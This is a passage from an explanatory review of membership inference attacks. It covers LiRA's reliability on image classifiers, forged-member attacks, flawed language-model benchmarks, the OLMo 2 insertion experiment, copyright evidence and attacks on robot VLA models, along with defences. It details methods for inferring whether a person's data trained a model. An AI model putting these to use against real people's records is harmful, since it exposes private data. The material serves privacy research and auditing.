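Across 41 model configurations, Jebreel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the loss ratio and LiRA's TPR. They describe models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable, but there is no clear safe limit. The ordinary model for shopping records had a ratio of 1.7 and leaked 4.5% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the CIFAR-10 model with a ratio of 1.9 leaked 2.7%. A very low ratio can also mean the model has learned too little to be useful. Because the ratio compares two averages, it could be low even if a few records were badly exposed.

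### Which records the test flags

Some developers use LiRA to find the records that most need protection. To check whether it finds the same records each time, Jebreel and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the sets of records flagged in any two runs overlapped by about half. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 records at least once, but only 367 in every run.

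Very few records score near such a strict threshold, and a small change in one model's confidence can move a record across it. The order of the records was steadier. When the researchers ranked all 50,000 by the gap between their member and non-member scores, the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. Two runs shared an average of 330 of their top 500 records, and about 70% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% in one run were still in its top 3%.

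A developer would therefore do better to protect a large share of the records at the top of the ranking than only those flagged in one run. Variation between runs doesn't protect people whose data is in an already public model, because the attacker faces one fixed model.

Using one threshold for all records also makes a single result hard to interpret. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the overall FPR is only the average of the records' individual FPRs. An overall rate of 0.1% could mean that 1% of records have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. A positive result for a record in that 1% would then be weak evidence, despite the low overall rate. They propose measuring each score in standard deviations from that record's non-member average, which gives all records about the same FPR. The offline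 version of LiRA already does this.

Jälkö and colleagues also found that a common way of training shadow models exaggerates the risk. Researchers often draw every training set from the same pool, typically taking half of it each time. The training sets overlap, so the models resemble one another more than independently trained models would. According to standard sampling theory, this roughly halves the variance of the scores, which makes members and non-members seem about 1.4 times as far apart as they are. A record with a true AUC of 0.76 would have a measured AUC of 0.84. Doubling the variance is the simplest correction, but it can overcorrect because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which does not depend on the pool.

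### The case that the threat is overstated

Three of the four researchers behind the LiRA re-examination have made a broader case against treating membership inference as a serious threat. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 13 prominent attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They asked whether each attack

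- worked on a model that was not overfitted
- worked on a model accurate enough for someone to deploy
- had a PPV of at least 95% when 10% of the tested records were members
- was affordable.

Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the PPV condition, and no attack met all four conditions. This was often because researchers had tested the attack on poor models, which does not show that it would fail on good ones. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, only 7 involved a model that was both competitive and not overfitted. The LiRA re-examination is more direct evidence because it tested the same attack on both kinds of model.

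The review also describes a "membership paradox". If a training set covers only part of a population, someone whose record is flagged can plausibly deny being in it, because the known details might also fit another person. If it covers everyone, as a national census does, everyone's membership is already known. The review concludes that the loss of accuracy from strong defences such as differential privacy is usually unjustified, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

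The argument from deniability is convincing when the attacker knows only a person's age and postcode. It is much weaker for a chest X-ray, which is unlikely to match anyone else's. The review also sets a very high standard by requiring inferences to be beyond doubt, since an insurer or employer could harm someone by acting on a 70% chance that the person has cancer.

### The worst-off records

Critics of average results argue that a system's privacy should be judged by how well it protects the people it protects least. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) imagine a system that reveals whether one person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. The system would pass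 a standard evaluation even though that person had no privacy.

Real models show a milder version of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure each image's risk separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was 4% for the whole collection but 99.9% for the most exposed image. A positive result for that image would therefore be right 91% of the time even if π were 1%. Mislabelled images were again among the most exposed, along with ambiguous or unusual ones, such as a boat on land.

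Those models had no special protection, but similar differences appear in models whose developers tried to prevent overfitting. For *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets. The attacks did little better than guessing on average, yet in every dataset a few patients were highly vulnerable. On a collection of skin images, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model, but for about one in ten with one of the largest. That larger model had first trained on 14 million general images, so transfer learning does not always protect everyone.

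Records from small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed. Knolle, quoted in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, said that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning". In one collection, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole collection, even though the models were trained to estimate breast density without the tumour findings.

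A single positive result remains uncertain even when the AUC is 0.95. If the member and non-member scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to a TPR of about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. The PPV is then about 69% when π is 1%. Knolle and colleagues also scored each patient by their most vulnerable record, which tends to raise the scores of patients with many records.

One attack required no training. It used a single public chest X-ray model as its reference against two other public models and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, however, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of this result.

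Much of the disagreement comes from considering different groups of patients. A low positive predictive value (PPV) for an outsider who tests records more or less at random should reassure most patients, but it offers little reassurance to the most exposed.

A low PPV for outsiders also doesn't justify a developer skipping an audit. The auditor can have the list of members, so π does not matter, and can train many models to measure each record's effect on the output. Aerni and colleagues recommend adding "canaries", artificial records that are as vulnerable as the worst real ones. With 500 mislabelled images as canaries, they needed only 64 models to closely estimate the risk to the most exposed CIFAR-10 image. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images instead gave a TPR of 63%, well below the 99.9% for the most vulnerable image alone.

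### Forged members

Someone can also produce a false positive on purpose. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that changes too small for a person to see can make a non-member image look like a member. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, the altered image keeps its correct label, and the model becomes unusually confident in that label. The same image can produce a false positive on several tests, including LiRA and RMIA, because they all treat high confidence as a sign of membership.

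Forged positives matter most when a test result serves as evidence. A photographer could alter a picture and then accuse a company of training on it, and a company facing a genuine claim could argue that the picture was forged. The strongest version of the attack requires white-box access to the model, which anyone has if the model's parameters are public.

Gao and colleagues also found a way to detect forgeries. Small further changes to a forged image tend to affect the model's loss less than the same changes to a real member of the training set, even when the model is equally confident about both. An investigator can check this most easily with white-box access, but can also estimate it somewhat less accurately from extra queries. A simpler safeguard would be to test only a copy of the picture that verifiably existed before the model did, since nobody could have tuned that copy to the model's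 responses.

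## Membership tests on language models

The classifiers in these studies mostly trained on tens of thousands of records, with many passes through the data. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, usually in only about one pass. Each text therefore has less effect on the finished model, which makes members harder to detect. Many researchers have still proposed membership tests as evidence for authors and publishers who accuse AI companies of training on their work.

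### Scores for a text

A language model gives each token in a text a probability p, based on the tokens before it. The common membership scores summarise these probabilities in different ways:

- The loss is the average of −log(p) over all the tokens. It has the same weakness as for images, because easy text has a low loss anyway.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses well, so the division partly corrects for it.
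- Min-K% averages −log(p) over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. It ignores the easy words and looks at the surprising ones, such as an unusual name.
- The reference ratio is the average of log(p) − log(r), where r is the probability that a reference model gives the same token. Ideally, the reference model resembles the target but has not trained on the text.

Suppose a text has five tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.5. Its loss is 0.82. With K set to 20, Min-K% uses only the fourth token and gives 3.00. If the reference model assigns that token a probability of 0.02 and the same probabilities to the others, the reference ratio is log(0.05/0.02)/5, or 0.18. The positive value means that the target assigns the text a higher probability than the reference model does.

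### Why language models are hard targets

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code. On another set of models, the attacks worked better the more times the developer had trained on the data.

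Membership is also less clear-cut for text than for photographs. In biomedical papers that were not in Pythia's training data, 41% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data. For code, the figure was 77%. A model may therefore have trained on much of a "non-member" in pieces. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a member, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased text can still contain the sensitive information a privacy auditor cares about.

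Training a reference model of the same size is expensive, so researchers may use someone else's instead. But developers collect much of the same web text, so that model may also have trained on the document being tested. Duan and colleagues found that most of the public models they tried made poor references and that combining them did not help.

### Benchmarks that measured dates

Some early tests seemed to work well. A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. The non-members could not have been in the training data of a model trained between those dates, but the split also gave the two groups different subjects and vocabulary.

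Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that did not use the language model at all. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words found 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later found 52.3%. Such "blind" classifiers beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks in the paper. Even a one-month gap between texts left differences. Scientific papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference with a deadline that month.

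Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed that an attack could score above chance without detecting any members. They replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that Pythia had not trained on, so neither group contained members. Min-K% still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.7. When both groups came from the same period and only one contained members, its AUC was close to 0.5.

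Removing duplicates can create a similar problem. If two nearly identical documents both end up in the training data, the developer deletes one, but if both end up among the non-members, both stay when the researcher compares the non-members only with the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the data, so texts used before a certain moment differ only by chance from texts used after it. The paper uses copies of Pythia models saved near the end of the first pass, and treats texts used before the save as members and those used after it as non-members. Blind classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, and none of the six published attacks tested had an AUC significantly above 0.5. However, the standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

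Other text is easier to detect. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The simple zlib score had the best average AUC, at only 0.68. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the more effective attacks averaged 0.88. Repetition did not explain the difference, because some web text that appeared more often in the training data was harder to detect. Without the matching, the AUC of individual attacks sometimes rose and sometimes fell, by up to 0.42.

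Some recent work still compares members with unmatched non-members. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, report large improvements from a white-box attack on models they had fine-tuned on a small set of questions and answers. Their non-members included questions about later events and questions with wrong answers. A model that knew the right answers would give the wrong ones a low probability, so the result may partly reflect factual knowledge rather than membership.

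### Why a high score is not proof

Better benchmarks alone would not make a membership test suitable as evidence against a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an accuser must show how often the test would give the same result if the developer had not trained on the text. Measuring this false positive rate would require retraining the model without the text, perhaps many times. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data and could not afford to retrain the model anyway.

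Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts is also an unreliable way to test whether a model trained on the text. A finished article may be easier to predict than a draft because it is better written. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still find the "Harry Potter" version more probable, because it would have trained on reviews and fan pages about him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, does not show that the developer trained it on the book itself.

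Random insertion gives a known FPR without any retraining. Before publishing a page, the owner picks a meaningless string at random from a set of N possible strings and hides it in the page. Later, the owner ranks all N strings by the model's loss. If the model has not trained on the chosen string, that string is no more likely than any other to be near the top, so

FPR ≤ k/N

for a test that accuses the developer when the string ranks among the first k. With a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, and a place in the top thousand would have a probability of at most one in a million.

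The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The owner must insert it before the developer collects the page, so the method cannot help an author whose book is already in circulation. A developer might also filter out text that looks random.

### LiRA on models of up to a billion parameters

Researchers who train their own models can decide at random which texts to include. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to test whether the earlier attacks had failed only because they lacked good reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, then ran LiRA using 128 reference models per target. LiRA compares a model's output on a record with the outputs expected with and without that record in the training data.

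After one pass through an amount of data suited to each model's size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, so LiRA was clearly better than guessing, but not by much. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was 0.689 for a model with 302 million parameters and 0.547 for one with 489 million. But when the team trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models leaked more.

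Repetition had a stronger effect. On a model with 44 million parameters, the membership test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training. On a larger model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Even LiRA's most confident results were unreliable. In one test, half of the texts were in the model's training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest, 713 were. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering even the easiest of those 713 word for word.

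### The OLMo 2 experiment

Hayes and colleagues measured how well an attack works, but the result depends on both how strong the signal is and how well the attack detects it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues separated these two factors by comparing a model with a nearly identical one.

The team used the smallest version of OLMo 2, which has 1 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had trained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. AI2 publishes the data and its order, so the team could repeat mid-training from the same starting point. The team replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with its own documents and left the rest unchanged. AI2's original run served as the control.

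The team used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange question-and-answer posts. The documents in each pair were similar in source and length, and the model predicted them about equally well before mid-training. The team chose one document from each pair at random to add to the training data. The main results cover 4,832 pairs whose chosen document was added only once and whose text was new to the model. To check that the text was new, the team searched all the earlier training data for overlaps of 40 words or more.

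For each document, the researchers calculated the reference ratio between the new model and the control, then subtracted its partner's ratio. The difference averaged 0.0221 per token, which means that training on a document once made its tokens about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the higher ratio in 85.4% of pairs. Random variation almost certainly did not produce this result.

The evidence was much weaker for a single document without its partner. The AUC was 0.767, and the true-positive rate (TPR) at an FPR of 1% was only 3.8%. At that threshold, 79% of flagged documents would be members if half the tested documents were, but less than 1% would be if only one in 500 were. The effect's standard deviation across documents, 0.0309, was larger than its average.

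Documents outside the training data also became more probable, which was part of the difficulty. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and arXiv papers the team had held out gained 0.0421 per token, almost twice the 0.0232 effect of training on a particular paper. Someone without matched non-members for comparison could easily mistake a general rise in the probability of physics papers for evidence that the model had trained on one of them.

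Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the true positive rate to 16.5%. The rate was 52% for StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% for arXiv papers. Adjusting each score for the random variation between its tokens raised the overall rate to 31.4%. Reaching these rates requires suitable non-member documents of each type, and some of the thresholds depended on only a few documents.

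### Weaker references and repeated exposure

No real attacker would have such a close control. Banaei and colleagues therefore tried two weaker references. One was another AI2 run with the same data in a different order, and the other was the published model from before mid-training. The last column shows how many matched pairs a test would need to detect a collection of training documents 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

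| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The second reference did almost as well as the exact control, but it used AI2's exact data mixture, which an attacker would have to reconstruct. Without a reference, the loss had an AUC of 0.519, Min-K% had 0.527 and the best-performing score had 0.566. These scores mainly measured how predictable a document was, and the matching had removed differences in predictability. Shi and colleagues had not matched their texts for predictability, which may be one reason some of their results were better.

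Repeated documents were much easier to identify. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

Later training weakened the effect of earlier documents. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect. By the end, they were still about as detectable as later ones, because the model changes more in response to each text early in mid-training. The two tendencies cancelled out under AI2's training schedule but might not under another.

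Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give better answers, a step called post-training. The team applied AI2's complete post-training recipe to both the new model and the control. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. Post-training therefore does not hide which data a developer used earlier, at least in this model. The experiment covered only one small model, and the inserted documents always started at the beginning of a training chunk, which may have made them easier to detect.

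### Why collections are easier to detect

Combining documents helps for the same reason as combining DNA markers: small effects in the same direction add up faster than random variation. With n independent pairs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.0309/√n. For 13 pairs, this is 0.0086, so the expected effect of 0.0221 is 2.6 standard deviations above zero. In general, a test with a 5% FPR and an 80% chance of success needs about

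n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)²

pairs, where d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. The first number in the brackets sets the FPR and the second the chance of success. Here d is about 0.71, which gives 13 pairs after rounding up. An FPR of 5% is high for an accusation, but reducing it to 0.1% would take only about 31 pairs.

Maini and colleagues had already proposed testing whole collections, which they call dataset inference. The claimant supplies published texts and comparable texts that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The method uses half of each set to learn which membership scores separate the two groups, then runs a statistical test on the other halves to check whether the difference persists. With about 1,000 passages, it detected the training data in every part of Pythia's collection and gave no false alarms when neither set contained members.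 However, the team counted p-values below 0.1 as detections, which would permit a false alarm in one case in ten.

Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the groups, so a larger collection would only make a wrong answer look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that had not been in the training data with StackExchange non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

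### Copyright claims and hidden probabilities

A newspaper with thousands of articles can use these tests more effectively than the author of a single book. A book can be divided into many passages, but they share a subject and a style, so their scores are not independent. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test reached an AUC of 0.726 on long arXiv papers using the first 4,096 tokens, and adding the rest of the paper barely improved it. Testing more text from the same work may therefore help less than testing more works.

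The newspaper would still need matched articles that the developer had not used. It could write articles in pairs and publish one of each at random, but few publishers would hold back half their work, and other websites might quote the published half. Hidden random strings demand less of the publisher and avoid the problem of quotation. For works already published, Zhang and colleagues consider long passages that a model reproduces word for word to be better evidence than a membership score.

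All the scores in this section also require the probability of every token in the claimant's text, which a chatbot that returns only its own written answers doesn't provide. Maini and colleagues suggest that a legal arbiter could obtain these probabilities from the developer. An arbiter with that authority could also ask for the training data, which would make the test unnecessary if the records were complete. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a test for collections that uses only generated text, but it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the claimant's samples.

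## Inferring training demonstrations from a robot's movements

Many newer robots learn their movements from recorded examples, and the way they move can reveal which ones. A developer can keep a chatbot's token probabilities private, but anyone nearby can watch a robot move. Membership tests, which try to determine whether a particular example was in the training data, have mostly produced weak results on language models but have worked far better on robots in simulation.

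### Recorded demonstrations

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and instructions into movements, learn mainly from demonstrations. In a demonstration, a person typically operates a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The complete recording is called a trajectory, and each step in it consists of an image, the instruction and the action that followed. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot arm's action as seven numbers, with three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it.

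Developers often fine-tune a general model by training it further on demonstrations of particular tasks. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was first trained on 970,000 demonstrations, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the field's training data has since grown to tens of thousands of hours of robot experience, supplemented by human video and simulation.

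A demonstration recorded in a home or hospital can show private rooms, someone's daily routine or the care of a patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a membership test could reveal whether a developer used such a recording. The same test could also help a company find out whether someone else trained a model on its demonstrations without permission. In *VLALeaks*, Luan, Liu and colleagues raise the same two concerns and point out that robot data is expensive to collect.

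### Scores for a single step

Peng and colleagues tested several scores for a single step of a demonstration. The first is the likelihood of the recorded action. Many VLA models express an action as a series of tokens, much like words, so the score is the average log probability the model assigns to the recorded action's tokens. This is the language-model loss with its sign reversed, and a score closer to zero suggests membership. A related score, confidence, uses the probabilities of the model's most probable tokens, so the attacker does not need the recorded action. Both scores require access to the model's probabilities.

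Action distance requires only the movement. The attacker gives the model the recorded image and instruction, then compares the generated action â with the recorded action a:

distance = |â₁ − a₁| + … + |â_d − a_d|

where d is the number of values in the action. Suppose that a simplified action has three numbers, and that the recorded one is (0.20, −0.10, 0.05). If the model generates (0.18, −0.07, 0.05), the distance is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.05. If it generates (0.30, −0.25, 0.00), the distance is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. With a threshold of 0.10, the attacker would flag the step as a member in the first case but not in the second. The second movement might still do the job perfectly well, since there are many ways to reach for a bowl.

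### Scores for a whole trajectory

An attacker with a complete demonstration can average any of these scores over all its steps. Peng and colleagues also tried two scores that ignore the recorded actions and look only at how the generated ones change over time. If the trajectory has T steps and â_t is the action generated at step t, then

smoothness = −(average size of â_t − â_{t−1})

curvature score = −(average size of â_t − 2â_{t−1} + â_{t−2})

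The size of a list of numbers here is the square root of the sum of their squares. Smoothness measures how much the action changes from one step to the next, and curvature measures how much that change varies. For a single number that goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, the average size of the change is 0.1 and the curvature is zero. For 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, the average size of the change is about 0.17 and the curvature is 0.3. The idea is that a model reproduces a demonstration from its training data steadily but makes more erratic predictions for one outside it.

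### The LIBERO experiment

The team used four benchmarks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and two other models, π0-fast and π0.5, on half of each benchmark's trajectories and held out the other half as non-members. For each benchmark, they then tested 10,000 steps from each half. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, with the TPR at an FPR of 1%:

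| Score for one step | OpenVLA AUC | OpenVLA TPR | π0-fast AUC | π0-fast TPR | π0.5 AUC | π0.5 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (training loss for π0.5) | 0.81 | 16% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.88 | 25% |
| Confidence | 0.84 | 20% | 0.68 | 11% | not tested | not tested |
| Action distance | 0.92 | 70% | 0.97 | 73% | 0.93 | 33% |

These attacks use no shadow models and apply the same threshold to every record. A single loss threshold had identified almost none of an image classifier's training data at a low false positive rate, so a true positive rate of 70% from the robot's movements alone is remarkable.

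Action distance worked much better than likelihood on OpenVLA, even though it uses less information. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each number. If the correct bin has a probability of only 40% but every other bin has less, the likelihood is mediocre, but the model still generates almost exactly the recorded number. The model would be unlikely to do this for all seven numbers if the movement were unfamiliar, which may explain the difference.

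Changing the number of bins affected the two scores differently, which supports the view that they measure different things. When Peng and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512, the likelihood score's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but the action distance score's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. A developer who checked only the likelihood score might wrongly conclude that finer bins protected the data.

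A positive result for a single step can still be doubtful. If only 1% of the tested steps were members, about 41% of the steps flagged on OpenVLA at an FPR of 1% would be members. With a stricter threshold, at an FPR of 0.1%, this share would rise to about 85% on OpenVLA but only to 38% on π0.5.

Whole trajectories gave much clearer results, because small differences add up over many steps as they do over many DNA markers. These are the average AUCs:

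| Score for a trajectory | OpenVLA | π0-fast | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action distance | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Curvature | 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Smoothness and curvature identified training trajectories almost perfectly on OpenVLA but poorly on the other two models. At a false positive rate of 1%, curvature identified 99% of OpenVLA's training trajectories, about 10% of π0-fast's and 7% of π0.5's. OpenVLA generates each action from a single image, whereas the other two models generate several future actions at once, which may make their movements smooth even in unfamiliar situations. The experiment did not test this explanation.

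Each trajectory test used only 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure a low FPR. Even with no false positives among 100 independent non-members, the true FPR could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if 1% of the tested trajectories were members, only about a quarter of the flagged trajectories would be members, even with a TPR near 100%.

### Were the two halves comparable?

Near-perfect results in this field have often come from a poor choice of non-members. Gomez, in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, found that most evaluations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, drew members and non-members from different collections. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, reported an AUC of 1.000 for an attack on a model of robotic surgery. The attack examined the lists of numbers that represented individual surgeons inside the model. The non-members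 were synthetic lists, so the attack may have learned to tell real lists from synthetic ones.

Peng and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by taking both halves from the same benchmark. On one of the benchmarks, action distance had an AUC of 0.505 for the original OpenVLA, before fine-tuning, so it did not distinguish the halves. That check could miss an uneven split of tasks, because a model that has learned none of the tasks will make large errors on all of them. Peng and colleagues do not say whether they divided the trajectories at random within each task.

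### Why robots leak more than language models

The training settings that Peng and colleagues published imply far more repetition than the single pass typical of a large language model. Across the four benchmarks, they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 846 trajectories for a total of 120,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 15.4 million examples. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) stored every second image from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations and obtained about 137,000, so the 846 trajectories, half as many, should contain roughly 137,000 images in total. OpenVLA therefore trained on each image about 110 times on average.

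Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. On one benchmark, the AUC of action distance reached 0.80 after only 1,000 training steps, or perhaps four passes through the data. One of the language models described earlier needed ten passes to reach a similar AUC, even though the attack on it used 128 reference models. The comparison is loose because the models and attacks were so different, but it suggests that the kind of output matters too.

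A robot's action consists of a few numbers, and OpenVLA's training loss depends only on how well the model predicts them. Action distance therefore measures almost exactly the error that training reduces. A chatbot's answer is a much less direct clue to its training data, because the chatbot can express what it learned from a document in many different words.

LIBERO may also encourage memorisation. Grachev and colleagues built a controller that looks up demonstrations resembling the robot's current situation and combines the movements that followed. It completed 91.7% of LIBERO tasks without a model trained to choose actions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, then asked a VLA model to pick up the salad dressing. The robot reached for the soup, apparently repeating a movement from its training.

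A model that handled more varied homes and objects might memorise less, but an unusual home could be easier to recognise than one of 50 similar demonstrations of the same simulated task. Peng and colleagues did not test real-world recordings or the much larger collections used before fine-tuning, so their results do not show how much OpenVLA leaks about its original 970,000 demonstrations.

### Watching a robot at work

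Peng and colleagues call action distance a black-box attack because it does not need the model's probabilities, but it does need the original image, instruction and recorded action. Smoothness and curvature need all the images and the instruction, but not the recorded actions. Someone watching a robot through a window would normally have none of these.

When the team replaced the instruction with a generic question about what the robot should do, the confidence score on single steps of OpenVLA fell to an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. An attacker might be able to guess a simple instruction, but the team did not test guessed instructions or new photographs of the same room. Random changes to the images reduced the leakage from action distance, which suggests that an attack using an approximate copy of the scene would be weaker.

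A working robot can drift away from the recorded trajectory, because a slightly different movement changes what its camera sees next. The experiment avoided this problem by giving the model the next recorded image whatever action it had just generated. An observer would also have to estimate the commands from the robot's visible motion, which its motors and controllers also affect.

Some evidence suggests that a robot's movements in normal operation could carry traces of its training data. Grachev and colleagues had VLA models carry out LIBERO tasks and measured how far their actions were from the nearest training demonstration. For each of the eight models compared, the typical distance was smaller than for held-out human demonstrations. This does not identify which demonstrations a developer used, because a model that produced an average of many human movements could also be unusually close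 to one of them.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows that a robot's movements can carry enough information to identify the model behind them. Finding an accidental trace of one demonstration is harder than detecting this watermark, because the owner adds the watermark deliberately and the detection method uses a secret key and authorised access to the robot.

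An attacker may not need to watch the robot. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) reports that many robot models are too large to run on the robot and rely on remote computers. If a remote service accepted stored images and returned actions, a customer could run the same test as Peng and colleagues. The most plausible user of the test is a company that suspects someone of copying its demonstrations, because it already has the recordings. To set a reliable threshold, it would also need comparable demonstrations that it had never shared.

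### Adding noise without ruining the movement

Peng and colleagues tested five defences for OpenVLA on one benchmark. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced leakage but made the robot succeed much less often, because the robot needs the same fine detail that reveals the training data. Random changes to the camera image caused similar problems.

The best result came from leaving dropout, which developers normally use only during training, on while the robot was working. This lowered the AUC of action distance from about 0.92 to 0.72, with a success rate of 67%, against around 70% for the ordinary model. Choosing actions partly at random kept the success rate at 72% to 74% but lowered the AUC only to 0.85. These figures do not measure how many members an attacker could still find at a low FPR.

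An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly might also undo much of the protection by averaging the answers. Averaging 100 independent answers reduces random noise to a tenth. The published tests do not include such an attacker. Stopping training earlier does not easily solve the problem either, since after 1,000 steps the AUC was already 0.80 and the robot succeeded only 60% of the time.

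Few researchers have worked on defences for robot models. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers and called model-level privacy protections sparse and fragmented. One approach is federated learning, in which each home or company trains on its own recordings and shares only the changes to the model. *ForgeVLA* (2026) applies this to VLA models but notes that unprotected changes can reveal training data. Keeping the recordings local also does not stop someone from testing the finished model to learn about them.

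A personalised robot can reveal its owner's preferences even to someone who has no recordings. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has learned how one person likes their food. Anyone who can run the model can discover those preferences by watching the robot cook. The paper's defence, PRoP, converts a user's password or other key into numbers that alter the network's internal calculations. The robot follows that user's preferences when given the right key and is meant to return to its general behaviour otherwise. Encrypting the whole calculation would also protect users, but in the paper's tests it was up to 10 million times slower, far too slow to control a robot. PRoP protects only what the robot learned from individual users, so anyone can still run the general model without a key and test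 whether its developer trained it on particular demonstrations.

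## Recovering the training data itself

Every membership test starts from a record that the attacker already has. Four other kinds of attack try to recover something the attacker does not have:

- Extraction gets a model to output its training data, such as a stranger's phone number.
- Reconstruction produces an approximation of a training input, such as a blurred picture of someone's face.
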